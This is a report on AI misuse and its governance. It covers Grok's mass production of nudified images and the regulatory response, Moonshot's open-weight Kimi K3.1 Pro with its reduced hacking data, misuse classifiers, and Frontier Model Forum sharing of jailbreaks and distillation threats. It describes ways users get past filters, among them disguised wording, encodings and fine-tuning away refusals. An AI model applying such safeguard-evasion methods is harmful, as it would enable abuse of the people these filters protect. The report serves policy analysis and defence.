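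Splitting one service between two companies also left gaps in the safety checks. xAI saw no need for a separate privacy assessment of @Grok because the account only gave people another way to reach existing tools, but this overlooked the fact that @Grok published its output automatically. Large platforms in the EU must report on the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, and argues that X should have assessed it, either as part of its own service or as a related system.

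### xAI's defence

xAI and X argue that users bear the main responsibility for what they ask Grok to make. They told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". They already had filters on requests and outputs, and checked for known child abuse images. SpaceX's AI subsidiary said in November that it had tightened its protections promptly, and that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police.

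The people who typed the requests are to blame for them, and every provider struggles with disguised wording. xAI kept tightening its limits. It stopped non-paying users from generating images in Grok's main image tool and agreed to annual outside audits of its safeguards.

Disguised wording cannot explain why plain requests worked. The first technical restrictions came more than ten days after the companies say they started investigating. The commissioner rejected the argument about responsibility because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. X said its changes had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner could not tell what total had halved, and xAI gave no comparable figures for its app and website.

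### What regulators had achieved by December

| Authority | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January | Lifted the blocks by 1 February, after promises or new safeguards in at least two cases |
| Ofcom, the UK online safety regulator | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | No provisional finding by mid-October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Opened investigations into X and xAI on 15 January | Found both in breach in June; considered the matter unresolved |
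| European Commission | Opened an investigation in January | No decision by 3 December |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November | Cases pending |

The temporary blocks probably put the most immediate pressure on xAI, but their effect is hard to separate from the public outcry because xAI introduced its main restrictions before the Philippines acted. In Canada, the companies refused the commissioner's most drastic recommendation, which was to suspend the image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked.

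In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, but that penalty concerned matters such as its blue checkmarks, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

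### Nudify sites existed before Grok

People could already undress someone in a photograph with "nudify" apps and websites, many of which build on openly available image models. The research company Graphika reported that 34 such services had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It is therefore unclear whether Grok caused new harm or only moved existing abuse to a more visible place.

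Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. She found that @Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, roughly 84 times the combined rate of the top five deepfake websites.

That ratio probably exaggerates Grok's share of all such images, because a nudify site can give its user a picture without publishing it. If one in ten of the 24 million visitors Graphika counted made a single picture, the sites would have produced 2.4 million pictures in a month, and researchers would not have seen most of them. The sites also often remove all clothing, whereas many of @Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear.

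The ratio is more informative about public humiliation. A picture under a woman's own post reaches her and her followers immediately, and making one took no special app. The sudden rise in late December and the fall after xAI's restrictions are good evidence that much of this public wave depended on Grok. They do not show that the users stopped, since some may have moved to nudify sites. Comparing those sites' traffic before and after 8 January would be a better test. Marsh also warns in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post inviting users to see a neighbour without clothes.

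On 2 December 2026, the EU began to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). It therefore applies to general-purpose tools like Grok as well as specialist sites, so a provider cannot lawfully compete in the EU by dropping these safeguards.

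Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers had barely started. On the day the ban took effect, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes the audit of the ten most popular sites. Nine were accessible, and together they attracted millions of visitors a month. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a checkbox confirming consent.

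The maximum fine of €35 million may deter a company with offices and customers in Europe. It is less of a threat to a site such as ClothOff, whose operator is a British Virgin Islands company with staff in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

### Removing pictures whoever made them

Platforms' removal duties apply whether an image came from Grok, a nudify site or a model on someone's laptop. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

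The removal duty took effect four months after the Grok wave, and would have missed much of it anyway. The Act covers nudity, sexual conduct and sexual fluids, so it does not cover an ordinary bikini picture. Victims must also find each picture before they can report it. At the rate Oh measured, @Grok would have posted another 320,000 images in the 48 hours a platform has to act on one request.

Hash lists save victims from reporting the same picture to every platform. An adult can compute a hash of the picture on her own device with StopNCII, a free service from the UK charity SWGfL, so the picture never leaves her device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, which can compare it with the pictures their users share. A US child protection organisation runs a similar service for people who were under 18 in the picture.

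These services use a different kind of hash from Content Credentials, whose hashes stop matching after the slightest change to a file. StopNCII hashes photographs with PDQ, which gives similar pictures similar hashes. Each hash has 256 bits, and by default two pictures count as a match if their hashes differ in no more than 31. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128. A platform can therefore recognise a copy that has been compressed or resized, but it may miss one that has been heavily cropped.

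A hash list can block only pictures that someone has already found and added to it. xAI checked for matches against lists of known child abuse images, but a picture that Grok had just made could not be on any list. If a woman has submitted a hash of one edited picture and a user then edits another photograph of her, she has to find the new picture and submit a new hash.

The protection also covers only the services that take part. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. Such duties can extend the protection to more platforms, but a teenager can still make a picture on a nudify site and send it to classmates through an encrypted messaging app, whose operator cannot see it.

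## Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model anyone can download and run

Many nudify sites build on image models that anyone can download and that their developers cannot recall. Since November 2026, anyone has also been able to download a language model only a few months behind the best closed ones, and its developer cannot recall it either. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its flagship model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after someone downloads it.

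### What Moonshot removed and what that achieved

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success.

As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data from an earlier training stage and to some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The skill came from broad training in coding, although nobody had set out to build a hacking model.

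Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that advance the overall frontier of hacking ability.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version that had kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results for both versions and two other open models.

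| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

An attacker could also make up much of the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that succeeds in a share *p* of single attempts would solve 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of tasks within three attempts. Moonshot's figures then give a *p* of about 54% with the security data and 43% without it. With five attempts, the released model would solve 94% of tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less. But someone running the model on private servers can keep trying without any provider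 noticing the failures and closing the account.

Few developers publish a comparison of this kind, and Maier suggests asking others to do so. Outsiders cannot repeat it because Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version, but they can test the released model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as a closed model Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. The results confirm that the freely available model still has strong hacking skills after the filtering.

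### What a developer can no longer do after release

Moonshot still runs Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and through its API, where it can log requests, screen them and close accounts. When somebody runs the model elsewhere, only whoever operates the servers can do these things.

| Where the model runs | Who can keep logs | Who can screen requests | Who can ban a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
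| A hosting company's servers | The host | The host | The host |
| The user's own servers | The user | The user | Nobody |

Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the few commands needed to start the model on a server. After that, Moonshot doesn't see the questions or answers, and it has no user account to ban.

Moonshot also cannot control whether the output has a watermark or signed metadata, because users can leave out the software that adds them.

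Closed providers can also correct mistakes after release. If a tester finds a way past Claude's safeguards, Anthropic can update its classifier for every user at once. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. So the developer of a downloadable model can count only on safeguards chosen before release, and users can easily undo some of those.

The model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, is a temporary obstacle for individual users. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) calculates that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes with strong compression, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Even the compressed version would fill at least 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company or a police force can run that, but a teenager at home cannot. According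 to the ChatGPT user who wanted to discredit Takaichi, Chinese police teams already used smaller open models on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

### How well the remaining safeguards last

Removing training data is the hardest of these measures to undo, because the model lacks the skill rather than just being trained not to use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could provide some of what was missing.

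Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than specialised biology because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. That probably explains why a model without the security data still solved 81% of the tasks.

Safety training is much less durable. It teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the underlying skill in place, so further training can reverse it, as it has been in the thousands of retrained models already in circulation. It still stops people who use the original version and give up after a refusal.

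Some developers also do less of this work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, was a few months behind the leading closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

Users can also remove a watermark built into the weights. It would catch people who never think to remove it, including many who pass off AI text as their own, but it would miss a propagandist with a competent engineer.

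Licences last as long as the copyright or contract behind them, but a developer can enforce them only against people it can identify and sue. They may not address misuse. For an earlier model, Kimi K2, Moonshot added a clause to a standard permissive licence that required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence. A developer without logs will rarely learn that a private user has broken a licence, whatever its terms.

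### What a hosting company could install

Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, so most will use it through a host, a company that runs open models on its servers and sells access. The developer gave up logs, accounts and control over answers, but a host has all three. A host can also read the numbers the model computes internally, so it could build a two-stage screening system like Anthropic's. Installing a misuse classifier that another company has already trained would be quicker.

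Independent tests of these ready-made classifiers have been discouraging. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested specialised products on harmless, borderline and harmful requests, with some of the harmful ones stated plainly and others disguised using three families of known tricks. The products recognised some familiar tricks, but some products caught almost none of the harmful questions asked directly. Detection could fall just as low when the disguise was unfamiliar, such as a simple encoding of the text.

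Asking a general-purpose language model whether a request was harmful worked much better than using the specialised products, which seem to detect the typical form of an attack rather than the user's intent. Newer products may do better, but a host should test a classifier on plain requests as well as on tricks. Using a large general model as the classifier costs more, because a second model has to read every request.

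Agarwal (2026) gives some evidence that the host's choices matter. He audited Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, and the same weights on another company's servers, which had none. The results differed substantially. However, the model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service and not on the other company's servers, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the filter.

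False alarms give hosts a reason to keep their filters loose. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 800 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. At the 0.05% false-alarm rate Anthropic reports for its own system, the classifier would stop about 5,000 harmless requests. A host with a poor classifier has to annoy many customers or let more misuse through, and dissatisfied customers can switch to another host that offers the same model.

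A legal duty on hosts could remove part of that competitive pressure. It would be fairly durable, because a host has an address, customers and expensive equipment. But it would have to cover most hosts to work, since one lax host can serve everyone the others refuse. It would also miss users who rent bare servers and install the model themselves. The company renting out those servers may know who the customer is but be unable to read the requests.

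### How far open models trail closed ones

A company's safeguards can contain a new ability only until an equally capable open model is released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between closed models and their open equivalents using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

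By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, then stood at 368. Lags at release have varied widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

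Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete. That length has doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

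Mozilla found a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that extrapolation is fragile, and AISI's tests of hacking ability do not support it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after the Anthropic model it matched, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

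The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions may end up in the training data. Raschka's figure of 64 days may therefore understate the lag on unfamiliar work. In Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall, according to 问舟.

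Use of open models is harder to measure. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in August that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The two figures are months apart, and the second leaves out ChatGPT. Fireworks is also only one host, and nobody counts the tokens that people generate on private servers. The comparison shows that people use open models heavily, but it doesn't show what share of total AI use they account for. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that this share will grow mainly in repetitive automated tasks.

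### Whether the delay makes policing futile

Critics of open release argue that it allows every closed provider's safeguards to delay misuse by only a few months. The AISI result is good evidence for this, because it concerns hacking and the testers had no stake in the model. Safeguards no longer delay access to abilities that open models already have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding about Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. The open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals by Anthropic or OpenAI could not have prevented this, but Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

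Defenders of open release reply that only the marginal risk should count, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and their own skills. Moonshot relies on this argument when it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Its test results also support the argument in one respect, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released Kimi. An attacker who wanted the best open model for that test therefore gained nothing from Moonshot's release.

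However, the answer depends heavily on the baseline. On this test, the release added nothing compared with DeepSeek's model, but 48 percentage points compared with Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published only three months earlier. If each developer compares its model with the latest rival, every release after the first can look harmless while freely available models keep getting more capable. Moonshot's own rule also allows this, since it lets open models improve as the best closed models do, as long as they stay behind them.

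These figures suggest that one developer's restraint achieves little alone. Moonshot accepted a score 9.5 percentage points lower by withholding the unfiltered version, but an attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. Still, publishing the unfiltered version would have raised the best open score from 85.7% to 90.5%. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four major open releases between February and August 2026, all from Chinese companies. According to Mozilla, Washington considered and rejected a US ban on publishing weights in 2026. Such a ban would therefore have left the strongest open models available. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology in October, but the draft's effect on published weights is uncertain.

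Closed providers' safeguards may also slow open models down. In July, UK and US government testers examined Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder reports that the model trailed leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws. One possible reason is that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as a US official had alleged. Those outputs would contain little about hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. If so, the classifiers limited a model that Anthropic did not control. Any such effect did not last, because Kimi K3.1 Pro solved far more of Moonshot's hacking tasks three months later.

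A delay is useful only if defenders act during it. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will become available without a closed provider's protections. Software companies can use that time to find and fix flaws with the strongest closed models, but many organisations install updates late, and some old systems never receive any. Moonshot argues that open models help because they let more organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack, but one case is not enough to tell whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

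The evidence on competition is stronger. Mozilla found in September that the best open model came within three points of the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing weights also lets other companies sell access to a model, while the developer can still earn money from its own service. AISI itself lists some kinds of AI safety research among the benefits of open weights, along with private hosting and adapting models to specific tasks.

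Many of the most appealing examples involve much smaller models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A developer could keep publishing such models while holding back its largest ones until defenders had prepared. That would give up fewer benefits than a general ban, but security teams and competing hosts would have to wait for the models they need most.

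## How rival developers share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can warn one another about people who misuse the models they run themselves, though they cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. The main channel for sharing these threats is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. If it works well, a user banned by one member should find it harder to start again at another.

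### What the members agreed to share

All of the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information. By May 2026 six companies were taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
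| Threats | People who may be trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, their methods, and technical traces of their activity |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or could act autonomously in dangerous ways |

The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, concentrating on large risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The "threats" category is also narrow, because it covers attacks on AI models rather than misuse of them in general. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names fits this category, but a propagandist who writes posts from an ordinary account doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories.

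Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better threat detection, safety tests and research. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks from a rival may test its own model against them or train it to resist them, but may not use them to make a more competitive product.

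Companies outside the Forum receive nothing under the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans for a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May, the Forum was still working on the pilot. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, nor any start-up is a member. Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers are not members either. Even if all six members learned to recognise a dangerous user, that user could still go to any of these companies.

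### From one company's discovery to another's defences

In the best-documented example, Anthropic published details of several jailbreaks, and the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies. It did the same with OpenAI's threat reports. A company that received the jailbreaks would presumably try them on its own models and train its classifiers to catch any that worked. But the Forum hasn't named a company that did so, or reported how much time passed between a discovery and another member's fix.

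Both examples also involved material the companies had published anyway, so the Forum mainly helped it reach the right people. Members have since shared more sensitive material, including whole collections of jailbreaks and descriptions of safety procedures.

The agreement allows members to share information about "potential threat actors", as well as about how threats work, and to use it to build profiles of those actors. The Forum has not specified whether members exchange account names, email addresses or payment details.

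Anthropic's handling of the dating-app fraud gives some idea of how a company decides what to share with whom, though nothing suggests that Anthropic shared this information through the Forum. Anthropic published several web domains and an internet address that the operators used, so any company could look for them. It sent details of the app-store publishers only to Apple and Google. It also told the other AI companies directly about the operators' use of their models and worked with them to disrupt it.

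The Forum describes its first-year results as "promising" and reports concrete safety improvements at member companies. It has also used the shared material to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. It has not published how many items members shared, how many accounts were banned as a result, or any named case in which one member's warning stopped an attack on another, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members exchange.

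There are reasons for secrecy. BSR, a consultancy, examined the human rights risks of Lantern, a similar exchange for child safety. It warned that publicity could help attackers manipulate such a system, expose companies to legal scrutiny, and encourage governments to demand user data. BSR suggested sharing some information with a select group and some with the public. These risks justify withholding a working jailbreak, but it is hard to see how a yearly total would help an attacker.

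### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs without permission, became the most prominent test of threat sharing in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, it attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The table gives Anthropic's minimum figures for each company.

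| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day in the September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
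| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | No total |

Anthropic may have become better at detecting such campaigns, so the table doesn't give a reliable growth rate. Still, in two weeks of July DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these companies mostly reached it through resellers that open large numbers of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Even an account that Anthropic banned after one day could have supplied hundreds of training examples.

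When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some accounts in that second group had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared list of banned accounts would soon become outdated, but a warning about the reseller's payment methods and internet addresses might help other providers block all of its customers.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other data about the requests, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate campaign that began by early July. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

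The US government has made similar accusations. ASIS International reported on an April White House memo alleging that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, including Moonshot, which they say used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own evidence, so their advisory is not fully independent confirmation. China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

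### What several companies could detect together

According to the three agencies, the Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider would notice. When a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The agencies therefore recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models.

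An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose a typical internet address sends 200 requests a day to each of four providers, with a standard deviation of 50. A distiller sends an extra 100 a day to each provider from every address it uses. At any one provider, these addresses average two standard deviations above normal. If the provider flags every address at or above that level, it catches about half of the distiller's addresses. It also wrongly flags about 2.3% of ordinary addresses, or 23,000 in a million.

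If the four providers add their counts together, the normal total is 800 requests. If the random variation at each provider is independent, the standard deviation of the total is 50 × √4 = 100. The distiller's 400 extra requests therefore put the total four standard deviations above normal. Flagging addresses at that level still catches about half of the distiller's addresses, but wrongly flags only about 30 ordinary ones in a million.

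The real benefit would be smaller, because an office that is busy on one provider's service is often busy on the others too. If the four counts always rose and fell together, the standard deviation of the total would be 200 and pooling would not help. The providers would also have to reveal how much each address uses their services, which is commercially sensitive.

Some distillation leaves no suspicious account to detect. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

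### How much the rivals actually shared

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Anthropic had already announced in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later described a much more limited exchange. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said that because of antitrust law, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since companies can share a list of suspicious addresses without planning a joint response.

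Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took place between May and July, after the reported sharing began. The campaign might have been even larger without sharing, so this doesn't prove that sharing failed. But the companies have published no example of a rival's warning stopping a distillation campaign.

### Whether companies share most when they could lose money

Critics could argue that the attention to distillation shows rivals cooperate best when their own revenue is at risk. Distillation threatens their business directly because many competing Chinese models are cheaper or free, as FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) points out. Anthropic has published far more detailed figures on distillation than the Forum has on anything its members share. The Forum's agreement leaves out most fraud, harassment and propaganda, whose victims are members of the public.

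However, the agreement originally focused on weapons, hacking and jailbreaks, a year before the reports about distillation. Anthropic also alerted other AI companies to the dating-app fraud, which cost app users money but posed no obvious threat to Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's warning about a returning user led Anthropic to the operation producing political tweets in Kenya.

Distillation is also partly a safety problem, because a copied model lacks the original provider's classifiers and account monitoring. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most tasks.

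Meserole's testimony is the strongest evidence against the claim that sharing works best where it protects revenue. Fear of antitrust law restricted members' discussion of distillation, which threatens their revenue, while they were already exchanging jailbreaks. A fairer criticism is that the sharing is too narrow. The six companies agreed to exchange information about threats to their models and about catastrophic misuse, but no comparable agreement covers a scammer or harasser who moves from one chatbot to the next.

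### What antitrust law lets competitors tell each other

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

A company that sends a jailbreak to a rival reveals nothing about its prices or customers, so it probably runs little legal risk. The most useful information about distillation, such as how many requests a reseller sends and what it pays, is also some of the most legally sensitive, because it could help the rival compete for an honest reseller's business. If companies jointly decided to refuse service to the same customer, that could look like a boycott.

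The antitrust rules have recently become less clear. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They had already withdrawn healthcare policy statements that protected certain exchanges of information, according to DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes them as still focusing at that time on enforcement against the sharing of competitively sensitive information.

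The uncertainty may deter companies from sharing even when it would be legal. Company lawyers need time to review each case, and a formal government opinion often takes months. Distillers move much faster. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Cybersecurity companies once had the same problem. In 2014, the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about hacking. FDD notes that this assurance did not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. It also could not protect companies from private lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the sharing of certain cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this Act already covers some research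 shared between AI companies, but recommends new legislation to make this certain.

On 23 July 2026, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information about six kinds of AI risk, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of these risks. It would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using the information for other purposes.

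The bill would protect smaller developers as well as Forum members. But its list of risks seems to leave out ordinary fraud and sexual deepfakes, so it would do little for most victims of either.

The more controversial part of the bill would let companies agree to delay the development or release of a model. Just Security, whose contributors had advised the bill's sponsors, argues that this could slow distillation, since a Chinese company needs access to only one of several similar American models. But an agreement to delay between companies that compete to release models first is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, and the department could ask a court to stop them.

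Officials and commentators have been suspicious of requests for wider antitrust exemptions. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration compared one request to digging a moat against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Others question whether the companies need an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

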